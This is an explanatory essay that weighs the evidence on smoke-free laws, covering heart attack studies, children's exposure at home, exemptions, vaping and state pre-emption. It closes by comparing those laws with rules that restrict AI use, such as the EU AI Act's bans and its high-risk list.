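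The size of the fall is again hard to explain. Scottish surveys cited by the Institute of Medicine found that average cotinine among nonsmokers dropped by about 39%. England's decline suggests that Scottish admissions would have fallen by around 4% without the law, which leaves 17 percentage points to attribute to it among people who had never smoked. If harm is proportional to exposure, a 39% cut in exposure could prevent 17% of their heart attacks only if secondhand smoke had been causing more than 40% of them. The 20 to 30% increase in risk implies that it caused at most 23%. Harm may rise steeply at low doses, which would narrow the gap, but it seems more likely that Scotland's admissions were already falling faster than England's, or that something else changed in the same year.

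In every before-and-after study, researchers can count what happened after a law but must estimate what would have happened without it. They can assume that nothing else would have changed, that outcomes would have changed as they did in a neighbouring place, or that the earlier trend would have continued. A wrong assumption biases the estimate of the law's effect, and counting more patients doesn't correct it.

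### Nineteen thousand Helenas

Shetty and colleagues used the trend in the rest of the United States to estimate how heart attacks would have changed in a region without a smoke-free law. They combined death certificates, claims from Medicare (the public insurance programme for older Americans) and a national sample of hospital records, covering various years between 1989 and 2004. Their statistical model accounted for each region's usual level of heart attacks and for national changes from year to year. They attributed any further change when a region passed a law to that law.

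The researchers found no statistically significant short-term fall in heart attacks. After workplace laws, admissions fell by 4.2% among adults aged 18 to 64 (95% interval from a 10.2% fall to a 1.7% rise) and rose by 2.0% among people aged 65 and over (95% interval from a 3.7% fall to a 7.7% rise). Heart attack deaths at all ages fell by 1.5%, which was also not statistically significant.

Then they used the same records to imitate the small studies. For each hospital in an area with a workplace law, they calculated how heart attack admissions changed from the year before the law to the year after, and subtracted the change at a hospital with no law. Doing this for every available pair gave 19,406 comparisons like the Helena study. The average difference was close to zero, and falls and rises of 10% or more were both common.

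Medical journals had published the falls in heart attacks after smoking bans but not the rises. Shetty and colleagues suggest that researchers who found a rise may have thought it implausible and never submitted it, though they could not show that anyone had done so. Their simulation still makes the large falls recorded in a few towns much weaker evidence that the bans worked.

Shetty and colleagues' null result also has limits. Its interval extends to a 10.2% fall, so it doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Their "workplace" category meant laws covering workplaces other than bars and restaurants, which left out some of the smokiest rooms. American employers had also begun restricting smoking before the laws did. The share of workers covered by workplace smoking restrictions rose from 25% in 1986 to 70% in 1993, so many of the laws may have done little more than make existing practice law.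 Shetty and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which extending smoke-free rules from 70% to 100% of American workplaces prevented about 1,500 heart attacks in the first year, less than 1% of the total.

As a check, they also counted hip fractures, which a smoking ban should not affect within a year. Hip fracture admissions among working-age adults fell by 5.1%, slightly more than the 4.2% fall in heart attack admissions. Neither fall was statistically significant, so the method passed the check. But the similar fall in hip fractures makes it unwise to read the 4.2% as a real effect that just needed a larger sample.

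### The shape of the trend

Barr, Diez and colleagues (2012), in *Comprehensive smoking bans and acute myocardial infarction among Medicare enrollees*, followed about six million people aged 65 or older from 1999 to 2008 in 387 counties, across nine states that all passed comprehensive laws. Heart attacks were already becoming less common, so the estimated effect depended on how the researchers assumed the decline would have continued without the laws. They found a significant drop in admissions in the year after a law when they assumed a straight-line trend, but the effect shrank to nearly zero when they allowed the trend to curve.

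Suppose, for example, that a county has 1,000 heart attacks one year, then 990, 970 and 940, because treatment is improving faster and faster. It then passes a smoking law that has no effect on heart attacks, and the next year it has 900. A researcher who fitted a straight line to the first four years would predict 925 and credit the law with preventing 25 heart attacks, a fall of nearly 3%, when better treatment had prevented them all.

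The most informative national study is from Italy, and its result also depends on the trend. *Effects of Italian Smoking Regulation on Rates of Hospital Admission* (Barone-Adesi, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2011) analysed 936,519 admissions for heart attacks and related emergencies between 2002 and 2006. Italy banned smoking in indoor public places on a single day in January 2005. Admissions dropped by 4% relative to the trend among people under 70 but did not change among older people. The researchers had decided in advance to split the data at 70, because younger people spend more time in smoky public places, so they did not choose the cutoff to suit the results.

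The raw figures show a smaller drop. Among men under 70, the admission rate per 100,000 was 253 in 2002, 250 in 2003 and 257 in 2004. After the ban it was 248 and then 250, much the same as in 2003. Most of the 4% therefore comes from assuming that the rate would have kept rising without the ban. That assumption may be right, and the effect was similar in northern, central and southern Italy. But with only three years of data before the law, a rising trend is hard to distinguish from one bad year.

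Researchers can reduce this problem by looking for a sudden change when enforcement begins, since most other causes of heart disease change gradually. In *Lower incidence of myocardial infarction after smoke-free legislation enforcement in Chile*, Nazzal and Harris (2017) used monthly records from 2011 to 2014 and found an abrupt fall in heart attacks when Chile began enforcing its law in March 2013. They ran the same analysis on conditions that a law should not affect immediately, including colon cancer and worn spinal discs. A sudden change is better evidence than a difference between two averages, though another policy that starts in the same month could still cause one.

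### What the reviews add

Frazer and colleagues' review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, included 77 studies from 21 countries. None was a randomised trial, because researchers can't randomly assign smoking laws to countries. Thirty-six studies tracked a series of measurements over time, 23 compared changes with those in a place that had no law or a weaker one, and 18 had no comparison group.

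Of the 43 studies of heart attacks and related emergencies, 33 found a significant reduction. Frazer and colleagues rated this evidence as moderate in quality, partly because several studies found larger benefits as laws became stricter or had been in force longer. The other evidence was weaker:

| Outcome | Studies finding a significant reduction | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks and related emergencies | 33 of 43 | Moderate |
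| Deaths from smoking-related disease | 8 of 11 | Low |
| Admissions for chronic lung disease | 6 of 11 | Very low |
| Admissions for asthma | 7 of 12 | Very low |

Counting studies in this way gives a study of Helena as much weight as a study of Italy, and it does not measure the size of the benefit. Some individual results are also too large to accept without question. In Ireland, one team found a 13% reduction in deaths from all causes over nearly seven years of follow-up. According to World Health Organization figures that Frazer and colleagues quote, tobacco in all its forms causes about one adult death in ten worldwide. The share may be higher in Ireland, but a ban on smoking indoors could hardly have prevented more deaths than tobacco causes. In Denmark, researchers found fewer heart attacks after the smoking ban but suggested that a separate ban on trans fats in food might have contributed.

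Akter, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Population-Level Tobacco Control Interventions and Health Outcomes*, found 144 studies of tobacco policies, 126 of them on smoke-free laws, and estimated average effects from the 60 whose numbers they could combine. After smoke-free laws, the odds ratio for cardiovascular events (heart disease, strokes and deaths from them) was 0.90 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.94). For an uncommon disease, this means about 10% fewer cases, such as 9 per 1,000 people instead of 10. The odds ratio for respiratory disease, symptoms and deaths was 0.83 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.96).

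These intervals are narrow because the combined studies are large, but combining studies does not remove errors they share. If many research teams mistook an existing decline for the effect of a law, the average will contain the same mistake. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Akter and colleagues estimated that real differences between studies accounted for about 88% of the variation in the cardiovascular results and 98% in the respiratory ones. Of 17 studies of cardiovascular admissions that they could not include in the average, nine found a reduction and eight did not.

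The significant fall appeared only in high-income countries. In low- and middle-income countries, which few of the studies covered, the odds ratio for cardiovascular outcomes was above 1, meaning more disease after the laws than before. The laws are unlikely to have caused this increase; more likely, heart disease was rising there for other reasons. Similarly, a decline with other causes in richer countries may have made the laws there look more effective than they were.

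### Did partial laws do worse?

Spain's January 2006 law banned smoking in indoor workplaces and public places but made exceptions for bars and restaurants. Owners of premises smaller than 100 square metres could choose whether to allow smoking. Larger premises could set aside up to 30% of their space for smokers. Spain removed these exceptions in 2011.

Agüero, Dégano and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of a Partial Smoke-Free Legislation on Myocardial Infarction Incidence*, studied the law in Girona, a province in the north-east. They used a register of 3,703 heart attacks among people aged 35 to 74, including those who died before reaching hospital. When they adjusted for the season and a straight-line trend, heart attacks were 11% less common after the law and deaths from them were 18% less common. The reduction was clear among nonsmokers and former smokers but not among current smokers.

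Taken literally, the estimates mean that Spain's partial law did more than twice as much good as Italy's comprehensive one, which is hard to believe. Girona's heart attack rate was already falling before the law, from 202 per 100,000 in 2003 to 173 in 2005. It was 161 in 2007 but 175 in 2008, slightly above its level in the last year before the law. Agüero and colleagues had no comparison area, and the law also banned tobacco advertising and reduced the number of shops selling tobacco.

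The age patterns also differ between studies, which is another reason for doubt. In Girona the fall occurred among people aged 65 to 74, with almost no change among younger adults, whereas in Italy younger people benefited and older people did not. Agüero and colleagues suggest that younger Spaniards spent more time in the bars that still allowed smoking, and that older people had more to gain because their hearts were already at risk. Both explanations are reasonable, but if a theory can fit either pattern, finding one of them is only weak evidence for it.

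Akter and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of comprehensive and partial laws across many countries. Frazer and colleagues, who did not pool the results, thought comprehensive laws worked better. They describe a Canadian study in which heart attack admissions fell significantly only when a smoking ban that already covered workplaces and restaurants was extended to bars. The reviewers may disagree partly because of how they classify the laws. Frazer and colleagues list Helena's law as partial, although the Institute of Medicine describes it as covering restaurants, bars and other workplaces.

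So we cannot tell from heart attack statistics whether exemptions matter. A more direct test is to measure cotinine, which the body produces from nicotine. Agüero and colleagues cite a study that found no drop in cotinine among Spanish workers in bars and restaurants where smoking was still allowed.

### How large an effect survives?

The estimates tend to shrink as the studies get larger:

| Place and ages | Cases counted | Change after the law | 95% interval |
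|---|---|---|---|
| Helena, adults (Sargent and colleagues) | 224 | −40% | −79% to −1% |
| Girona, 35–74 (Agüero and colleagues) | 3,703 | −11% | −19% to −3% |
| Italy, under 70 (Barone-Adesi and colleagues) | 455,626 | −4% | −5% to −2% |
| Italy, 70 and over (Barone-Adesi and colleagues) | 480,893 | 0% | −1% to +2% |

This is what we would expect if small studies were published mainly when they found large effects. Pooled estimates have also fallen. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of smoke-free legislation on acute myocardial infarction*, found a 13% reduction. A decade later, Akter and colleagues found a 10% reduction for a broader group of outcomes.

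The most plausible estimate is that heart attack admissions fell by roughly 2 to 4% in the first year or two, mostly among people below retirement age. Barone-Adesi and colleagues cite a large English study that found a 2% fall after adjusting for trends. The laws may have had no effect, particularly where employers had already made workplaces smoke-free, and no effect is the best estimate for older Americans. Larger long-run effects are also possible. *Association of Indoor Smoke-Free Air Laws with Hospital Admissions* (Loomis and Juster, 2012) found reductions of 18.4% in Florida and 15.5% in New York more than three years after statewide laws. But estimates over longer periods depend more on guessing the underlying trend correctly.

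Even a reduction of a few per cent in admissions affects many people. Barone-Adesi and colleagues' model implies 7,100 fewer admissions in Italy in just under two years, at little cost. They compare this with the decline in smoking from 31.7% to 21.8% of Italy's population between 1980 and 2000, which another team estimated had reduced deaths from coronary heart disease by 3.7%. Short-term studies of heart attacks would not capture slower benefits, such as fewer lung cancers.

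### Did fewer people smoke?

A smoke-free law could do much more for health if it also led smokers to quit. Frazer and colleagues found inconsistent evidence that these laws reduce smoking. The broadest study in their review covered 21 places, including 13 American states and four Canadian provinces. Smoking was already declining in all but three of them. After the laws, it dropped at once in Ireland and Washington state, and began to decline faster in six American states. In the other 13 places, the trend did not detectably change.

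Smoking rates improved only briefly in several countries. In Scotland, smoking dipped just before the ban and then went back to declining at its earlier pace. In Italy, one study found a short-term effect, but another that followed smoking for eight years after the law found no change in the long-term decline. Results were better in one Kentucky county, where smoking fell more than in other counties, and among pregnant women in some places. Even when smoking falls, it is hard to tell how much the law contributed, because governments often raise tobacco taxes or run anti-smoking campaigns around the same time.

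Most people killed by tobacco are smokers. Frazer and colleagues quote World Health Organization figures that attribute 600,000 of the six million annual tobacco deaths to secondhand smoke. A rule about where people may smoke protects bystanders directly, but it can prevent the other nine-tenths of the deaths only if smokers smoke less.

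## Exposure and compliance studies: where smoke-free laws leaked

Smoke-free laws in Canada seem to have moved some smoking to new places. *Public-Place Smoking Laws and Exposure to Environmental Tobacco Smoke (ETS)* (Carpenter, Postolek and Warman, 2011) compared cities that adopted such laws with cities that had not yet done so. It found that the laws had no measurable effect on how much people smoked, even though they reduced exposure to other people's smoke by about 65% in bars and 75% in restaurants. Stricter laws reduced exposure more.

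Smoking could have moved from the venues the law covered to homes, doorways or exempt venues. Homes matter most because children live in them, but researchers disagree about whether smoking moved there.

### Did smokers take it home?

Opponents of the British laws based their case on the claim that bans would move smoking into the home, according to *Prevalence of smoking restrictions and child exposure to secondhand smoke*. The best evidence for this claim comes from the United States, where Adda and Cornaglia (2010), in *The Effect of Bans and Taxes on Passive Smoking*, concluded that smoking bans had increased nonsmokers' exposure, especially children's, by driving smokers into private places. They also concluded that higher tobacco taxes reduced exposure.

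The two economists used cotinine samples from a national health survey to measure how much smoke nonsmokers had absorbed, and time-use data to measure how long smokers spent in bars and restaurants. Because states changed their taxes and smoking laws at different times, the economists could compare the changes in one state with those in others.

*The Effect of Taxes and Bans on Passive Smoking* (Adda and Cornaglia, 2006), an earlier working paper, describes the cotinine analysis at length. It uses samples collected from 29,667 nonsmokers between 1988 and 2002. The body clears half its cotinine in about 20 hours, so a sample reflects the last few days. Like Shetty and colleagues' model of heart attacks, the paper's model allows for each state's usual level and for national changes from year to year. It also separates the effects of taxes from those of smoking restrictions. If average cotinine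 fell by 0.2 nanograms per millilitre in a state that did not change its laws, but by only 0.1 in a state that banned smoking in restaurants, this method would count the ban as raising exposure by 0.1, even though exposure fell in both states.

Adda and Cornaglia found that restrictions had no detectable effect on nonsmokers on average across all kinds of places. Cotinine fell after states tightened the rules for schools and shopping malls, but rose after they did so for bars, restaurants and other leisure venues. Among children aged four to eight, a typical tightening of the leisure rules (one standard deviation) raised cotinine by about 0.65 ng/ml, roughly what a smoker absorbs from a twentieth of a cigarette.

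Six-year-olds rarely go to bars, so a ban there is very unlikely to have raised their exposure directly. The rise exceeded 1 ng/ml among children who lived with smokers and was close to zero among other children. It was also larger in winter, when families stay indoors. Adda and Cornaglia inferred that parents were smoking at home instead. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the time-use data in the 2010 article supported this, since smokers spent less time in bars and restaurants after a ban but were no more likely to quit.

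Smokers can't avoid a tobacco tax by smoking at home. In the working paper, a 10% rise in the tax reduced nonsmokers' cotinine by 3 to 4%, and by about 8% among the youngest children. Smokers reduced their own smoking by a smaller percentage, so they seem to have cut back first on the cigarettes they smoked near children.

Tighter restrictions raised exposure among the poorest third of nonsmokers and lowered it among the richest third. Smoking is more common in poorer households, so when bans move smoking from bars to homes, the children exposed are more likely to be poor.

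The working paper's estimates for leisure venues are too large to take literally. Adda and Cornaglia scored restrictions from 0 (none) to 3 (a total ban), and a typical change within a state was 0.2 to 0.3 points. If a change of 0.3 raises a young child's cotinine by 0.65 ng/ml, a move from no restrictions to a total ban would raise it by 6.5 ng/ml. Yet nonsmokers who lived with smokers averaged only 1.47 ng/ml. In the same analysis, Adda and Cornaglia estimated that tighter rules in malls lowered young children's cotinine by about 0.60 ng/ml, which almost cancels the rise. If states tend to tighten both sets of rules together, the two effects are hard to separate statistically, and the estimates may be large and opposite in sign. The published article used different data on the laws and counted only completely smoke-free ones, so it may not have this problem.

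Carpenter and colleagues raise another problem with both versions, which is that a cotinine sample doesn't show where the person breathed the smoke. They used Canadian surveys in which people reported where they were exposed, and found no consistent increase in cars, in other people's homes or in the respondents' own homes. But their main sample was adults aged 18 to 64, so it could have missed an increase among children.

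In June 2025 Adda was still citing the finding, this time against France's plan to tighten its public smoking ban, according to RFBerlin (2025), the Berlin research institute where he is a director. The new French rules mainly covered outdoor places such as parks and beaches, and American data from the 1990s on bars and restaurants are a weak guide to how smokers respond to outdoor bans.

### Fifteen studies, before and after

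*Impact of public smoking bans on children's exposure to tobacco smoke* (Nanninga, Lhachimi and Bolte, 2018) pooled 15 studies that measured children's exposure at home before and after a public smoking ban. The relative risk was 0.72 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.83), so for every 100 children exposed at home before a ban, about 72 were exposed afterwards. Only two studies found a rise, and one of them, from Spain, followed just 118 boys.

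This answer is less clear than it looks, because real differences between the studies accounted for almost 99% of the variation in their results (I²). Three studies of older children, in Ireland, Scotland and Wales, found almost no change (relative risk 0.96). Four studies of very young children had an average relative risk of 0.57, but its interval included a possible rise.

Exposure fell by about half in countries whose laws had exemptions or varied by region, but by only 17% in countries with comprehensive laws. If the laws had caused the falls, the stricter ones should have reduced exposure at least as much. It seems more likely that parents in many of these countries were already smoking less around their children. Almost none of the 15 studies had a comparison group that could have revealed such a decline, and one of the American studies compared 2000 with 2010, long enough for other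 causes to have reduced exposure.

Most of the figures also came from parents, who may be less willing to admit to smoking near a child after a national campaign against it. Nanninga and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because eight of the studies also measured nicotine or cotinine in the children and almost always found the same pattern. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that bans did not usually cause a large increase in smoking at home, but much weaker evidence that they caused a decrease.

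### Smoke-free homes in England and Bavaria

England has better data on trends, because researchers have measured children's cotinine there for decades. *Children's exposure to second-hand smoke 10 years on from smoke-free legislation* (Tattan-Birch and Jarvis, 2022) found that average cotinine among nonsmoking children fell by 90% between 1998 and 2018. Fewer parents smoked, and those who did became less likely to smoke at home. Among children with a smoking parent, the share living in a home where nobody smoked indoors on most days rose from 17% in 1998 to 76% in 2018.

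England's 2007 ban on smoking in public places did not apply to private homes. The table shows how fast exposure to smoke at home declined among children with a smoking parent.

| Period | Average yearly fall in the share of smokers' children exposed at home |
|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 2.3% |
| 2004–2007, during the national debate about a ban | 7.7% |
| 2007–2010, after the ban began | 9.7% |
| 2010–2018 | 6.4% |

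This is the best evidence of norm spillover, but the biggest change came before the ban, when the decline more than tripled in speed while the country debated the law. The further acceleration after 2007 was not statistically significant. Tattan-Birch and Jarvis credit the ban with helping to make smoking in enclosed spaces seem abnormal, but the timing suggests that the public debate did at least as much.

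Saliva tests gave some support to parents' reports of smoke-free homes. In 2018, children of smokers averaged 0.15 ng/ml of cotinine if their home was reportedly smoke-free and 0.76 ng/ml if it was not. However, the share of children in participating households who gave a saliva sample fell from 81% to 35% over the two decades. The researchers weighted the results to allow for this, but the children who gave no sample may have been exposed to more smoke in ways that weighting cannot correct.

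The Bavarian figures are similar. El Sharkawy, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Change in exposure of children to second-hand smoke*, analysed six surveys of parents whose children were about to start school, with 32,443 participants in all. The share of parents who said that at least one of them smoked at home in front of the children fell from 9.3% in 2004 to 2.5% in 2016.

Bavaria's ban came into force in 2008. The share had fallen by 0.9 percentage points between 2004 and 2005, and fell by another 2.6 points over the three years to 2008, about the same annual pace. These figures give no evidence of displacement, or that the ban sped up the decline. El Sharkawy and colleagues avoid crediting the ban. The response rate fell from 78% to 54%, and the later surveys included many more highly educated parents, who are less likely to smoke around their children. The researchers adjusted for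 education, but not for other differences between parents who responded and those who didn't.

### Two answers from Hong Kong

In January 2007 Hong Kong banned smoking in all indoor workplaces and restaurants and in many outdoor places, including nearly all the common areas of public housing estates. *Secondhand Smoke Exposure and Maternal Action to Protect Children from Secondhand Smoke* (Chan, Cheung and colleagues, 2014) studied families in which the father smoked and the mother did not. Among mothers with a baby of 18 months or younger, the share who said that the child breathed smoke at home fell from 87% before the law to 29% after it. The researchers also compared hair samples from 34 families before the law and 34 similar families after it. The typical nicotine level in the children's hair was almost 90% lower in the later group.

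But another team surveyed primary-school pupils in 2006 and 2008 and found that the share who reported smoke at home in the past week rose from 10.2% to 14.1%, although about as many parents smoked as before. This was the only study in the 2018 meta-analysis to find a statistically significant rise.

Chan and colleagues suggest that mothers of babies worry more about smoke than mothers of schoolchildren do. A father might stop smoking beside a baby but still smoke in front of an eight-year-old. It may also matter who answered the questions, because a campaign against secondhand smoke gives mothers more reason to deny that their babies breathe it and children more reason to notice it.

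Both results are uncertain. In the study of babies, the share of mothers with an exposed child who said they took the child away from the smoke rose from 6% before the law to 92% after it. A restaurant ban is unlikely to have caused such a large change in two or three years. The earlier families came from trials of advice for smoking households and the later ones from an ordinary survey, and the two groups differed in income and education. The researchers adjusted for those differences, but the size of the change suggests that the groups differed in other ways too. The survey of schoolchildren was much larger, but it had no comparison group and relied on what young children remembered.

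### How both findings could be true

Housing may explain part of the disagreement. An English or Bavarian parent can often smoke in a garden or on a doorstep. A father on the twentieth floor of a Hong Kong housing estate had to go down to the street to avoid smoking at home, because the new law also covered the corridors and courtyards. If a law bans smoking in nearby outdoor places as well as in bars, the living room becomes the easiest place to smoke.

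The studies also cover different periods. During the American study, from 1988 to 2002, average cotinine halved among nonsmokers in smoke-free households but showed no such decline among those who lived with smokers. American smokers had apparently not yet accepted that they should keep smoke away from their families. In England, most of the change in smokers' homes came after 2004. A ban may therefore push smoking into homes if people still accept it there, but help to drive it out if they have begun to object. In the Chinese city of Guangzhou, smoking in homes hardly changed after a smoke-free law, falling from 91.0% to 89.4%, according to *Smoking behaviors before and after implementation of a smoke-free legislation in Guangzhou*.

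Finally, most studies in the meta-analysis counted how many children were exposed at home, while Adda and Cornaglia measured how much smoke children absorbed. In an invented example, 60 of 100 smokers' children live in smoky homes before a ban and have 1.5 ng/ml of cotinine each, while the others have none. After the ban, only 45 live in smoky homes, but their parents smoke more there and these children have 2.2 ng/ml each. The number of exposed children has fallen by a quarter, but average cotinine across all 100 has risen from 0.90 to 0.99 ng/ml.

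This did not happen in England. Tattan-Birch and Jarvis found that children whose parents still smoked indoors averaged 1.60 ng/ml both in 2005, before the ban, and in 2008, after it. It may have happened in the United States, where the working paper found the largest increases among children who already lived with smokers.

Bans probably pushed some smoking into homes in some places, especially early on and among poorer families. Nobody has shown that this was common, and smoking at home kept declining in the countries with the longest records.

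### Doorways

The Canadian study found clear displacement only at building entrances, where nonsmokers became more likely to report breathing smoke. Most people are still better off. For example, a bartender who used to spend eight hours in a smoky room now walks through smoke at the start of each shift.

Surveys that ask only whether someone was exposed to smoke can miss much of a smoke-free law's benefit. In Barcelona, the share of nonsmoking adults who reported exposure at work or in education fell only from 42.9% to 37.5% between 2004–05 and 2011–12, a change that was not statistically significant. Over the same period, their average cotinine fell by 87%, according to *Impact of the Spanish Smoke-Free Legislation on Adult, Non-Smoker Exposure*. One explanation is that many people were still exposed to some smoke every week but breathed far less of it. Spain's 2011 law also addressed some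 outdoor smoke by covering hospital grounds and playgrounds.

### Casinos, small bars and smokers' clubs

Other leaks came from exemptions in the laws themselves. New Jersey, where a court had protected Donna Shimp from her colleagues' smoke in 1976, passed a statewide smoke-free law in 2006 that exempted casino floors. Nevada's voters did the same that year. Both exemptions reflect the money at stake, and they left card dealers with less protection than office workers, although the dealers breathed more smoke.

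Small venues were often exempt too. Some American laws left out restaurants with fewer than 50 seats, and Spain's 2006 law let the owners of small bars choose whether to allow smoking. Smoke fills a small room faster, but supporters of these exemptions usually argue that a small bar has no room for a separate smoking area and would lose its regulars. When only some bars are smoke-free, their owners risk losing customers to bars that allow smoking, and a rule that covers every bar removes that risk.

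Exemptions also give businesses a reason to reclassify themselves. After Bavaria's law took effect in 2008, many pubs declared themselves private clubs for smokers and signed up customers at the door. The state government loosened the law in 2009 to allow smoking in small pubs. Campaigners then forced a referendum, and in July 2010, 61% of voters backed a ban without these exceptions. The Bavarian surveys of parents therefore compare the years before 2008 with a period in which the law changed twice.

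### Who catches the smoker?

Smoke-free laws are easy to enforce because everybody in the room can see and smell the smoke, and most of them would rather not breathe it. An inspector doesn't have to catch anyone in the act if a customer complains, and a waiter can usually end the offence by asking the smoker to go outside. It is harder to notice a pupil using a chatbot for an essay, and the pupils nearby may have no reason to mind.

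Many laws also make the owner responsible. Under England's Health Act 2006, a smoker faces a fine of up to £200, but a manager who fails to stop people smoking faces one of up to £2,500. The owner is there every evening, so is much easier to find than a passing customer, and has a licence and a reputation to protect. In effect, the law uses thousands of publicans as unpaid inspectors. This works less well if the owner profits from the offence, as a bar owner might by letting customers smoke, so the fine has to be larger than the profit.

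In Hong Kong, by contrast, managers may tell a customer to stop smoking, but the law penalises the smoker and not the manager, which leaves more work for officials. The authorities issued 3,780 summonses for smoking offences in 2007 and 7,305 in 2008. According to Chan and colleagues, the enforcement budget had risen from $0.9 million in 2006 to $3 million in 2007, so the rise in summonses may reflect more inspectors rather than more smoking. The government did not expand its services for smokers who wanted to quit until 2009.

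In richer countries most venues obeyed almost at once. English inspectors found about 98% of premises compliant in the first year. Such figures probably overstate compliance slightly, since inspectors tend to visit during working hours and most violations happen late at night, but the large falls in cotinine confirm that bars became smoke-free.

Compliance is often worse in poorer countries. India has banned smoking in most indoor public places since October 2008, with exceptions such as smoking rooms in larger restaurants and hotels. In a national survey about a year later, 29.9% of adults who worked indoors said they had recently breathed other people's smoke at work, and seven years after that the figure was 30.2%. The maximum fine was 200 rupees, about $3 at the time, and many Indians work in small shops and workshops that inspectors rarely see. The text of the Indian law resembles that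 of many European ones, but compliance differs because smokers in India have less reason to expect a penalty or a complaint from people nearby.

### Vaping and the wording of the law

Electronic cigarettes reached Britain and the United States around 2007, after many smoke-free laws had passed. They heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour without burning anything. England's Health Act defines smoking in terms of tobacco and other lit substances, so it does not cover e-cigarettes. Pub landlords may forbid vaping, but the law doesn't require them to.

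Some governments have since rewritten their rules to address vaping, which their smoke-free laws had unintentionally left out for years. California added vaping to its law in 2016, and New York did so in 2017. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act of 2026 gives ministers the power to make places vape-free.

Whether the gap did much harm is less clear. Vapour contains far fewer toxic substances than smoke, and some smokers switch to vaping completely, which is better for them than continuing to smoke outside. Others vape indoors and smoke outdoors, so the ban no longer inconveniences them enough to make them quit. Children who inhale nicotine from other people's vapour or smoke have cotinine in their saliva. English children's cotinine levels were still falling in 2018, after several years in which vaping had been common, so vaping at home had not cancelled the gains from less smoke. Cotinine tests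 cannot show whether children were inhaling other chemicals in the vapour.

### Weak state laws that blocked strong local ones

The last leak was created deliberately through pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars lower ones from passing stricter rules. American tobacco companies had trouble stopping town councils, as Milov described, so they backed weak state laws that took the decision away from the councils. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the industry's Tobacco Institute, said in 1995 that the companies could never win at the local level, so they had made pre-emption their first priority.

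North Carolina, the country's largest tobacco grower, passed a law in 1993 that required many state-controlled buildings to set aside a fifth of their space for smokers where practicable. The law also stopped local governments from adopting stricter rules after a deadline that October. Legislators could vote for a law like this and claim to have done something about smoking. The state did not ban smoking in restaurants and bars until 2010.

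Pre-emption, where a state forbids local rules, delayed individual bans and also prevented local arguments over them. In Canada, many cities restricted smoking before their provinces did, and Carpenter and colleagues found that these city laws also reduced exposure. Local bans let people see that restaurants survived, and the arguments over them may have changed habits at home, as the national debate seems to have done in England.

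Public health groups spent years getting these clauses repealed. The CDC, the American public health agency, counted 19 states that pre-empted local rules on smoking in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004. Five years later, 12 states did. By 2010, 22 states banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars, without exceptions for smoking rooms or small firms, according to a campaign group's count that Carpenter and colleagues cite.

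More than fifty years after Arizona's first restrictions, comprehensive laws still cover only 62.8% of Americans, according to the American Cancer Society. Many of the rest have some protection. Florida's voters banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 2002, but the measure exempted bars that serve little food, and cities cannot ban smoking in those bars because the state reserves the regulation of smoking for itself. Since 2022, the state has let cities ban smoking on their own beaches and in their parks, except for unfiltered cigars.

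## Laws that keep AI out of particular settings

Rules on where and how people may use AI have come much faster than smoke-free laws, which took decades to spread. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted eighteen American state laws, none of which had been in force a year and a half earlier. The European Union adopted a broader law, the AI Act, in 2024 and has since postponed a large part of it. Most of these rules forbid or regulate particular uses by particular people, and few exclude AI from a physical place as smoke-free laws exclude smoking. Their reach therefore depends heavily on how they define those uses and people.

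### Emotions at work, faces in the street

The AI Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law. Two of the bans apply only in certain places, but most apply everywhere. For example, nobody may use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly because of the score.

One ban covers AI used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education. Companies may not sell or use such AI there except for medical or safety reasons, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The law firm Freshfields explains that the ban applies in these places because of the imbalance of power there. An employee, for example, can hardly ask an employer to switch off a camera. This imbalance is one answer to Ball, who asked why software should not infer emotions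 from a face when any colleague may.

Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties. A call centre may therefore use software to detect anger in callers' voices but not in its employees' voices.

The other ban tied to a place stops police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. Police use of facial recognition on recorded footage falls under the high-risk rules instead. A separate ban, on predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, applies everywhere. It does not cover software that helps an officer assess a suspect already implicated by verifiable facts.

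The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which gives August 2025 as the start of enforcement. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026 instead. Member states were still choosing enforcement authorities in May 2026, so for well over a year employers faced a ban that hardly anyone was in a position to enforce.

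### The Annex III list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. These uses stay legal. A company may sell software that sorts job applications, but it must manage the risks, train the software on suitable data, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it. The employer has duties too, such as appointing that person. This approach is much like that of the Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised for its paperwork, although the European list of uses is more specific.

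The education entries cover software that decides who is admitted, marks pupils' work, assesses what level of education they should receive or watches them for cheating in exams, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. In each case, an institution is using AI on its pupils. Stan (2026) points out in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* that the Act does not regulate AI used by pupils. A school that buys marking software will have legal duties under the Act, but a pupil who gets a chatbot to write an essay will not. This was probably deliberate, since the lawmakers called AI in education important for teaching digital skills and critical thinking in the European Commission's *Recital 56*, part of the Act's preamble.

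Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which gives companies some control over whether the duties apply to them. A company whose product is on the high-risk list can avoid most of the duties by concluding that the product poses no significant risk. It must record its reasons, register the product, and show the reasons to the authorities if asked. Bavarian pubs similarly avoided the smoking ban by declaring themselves smokers' clubs.

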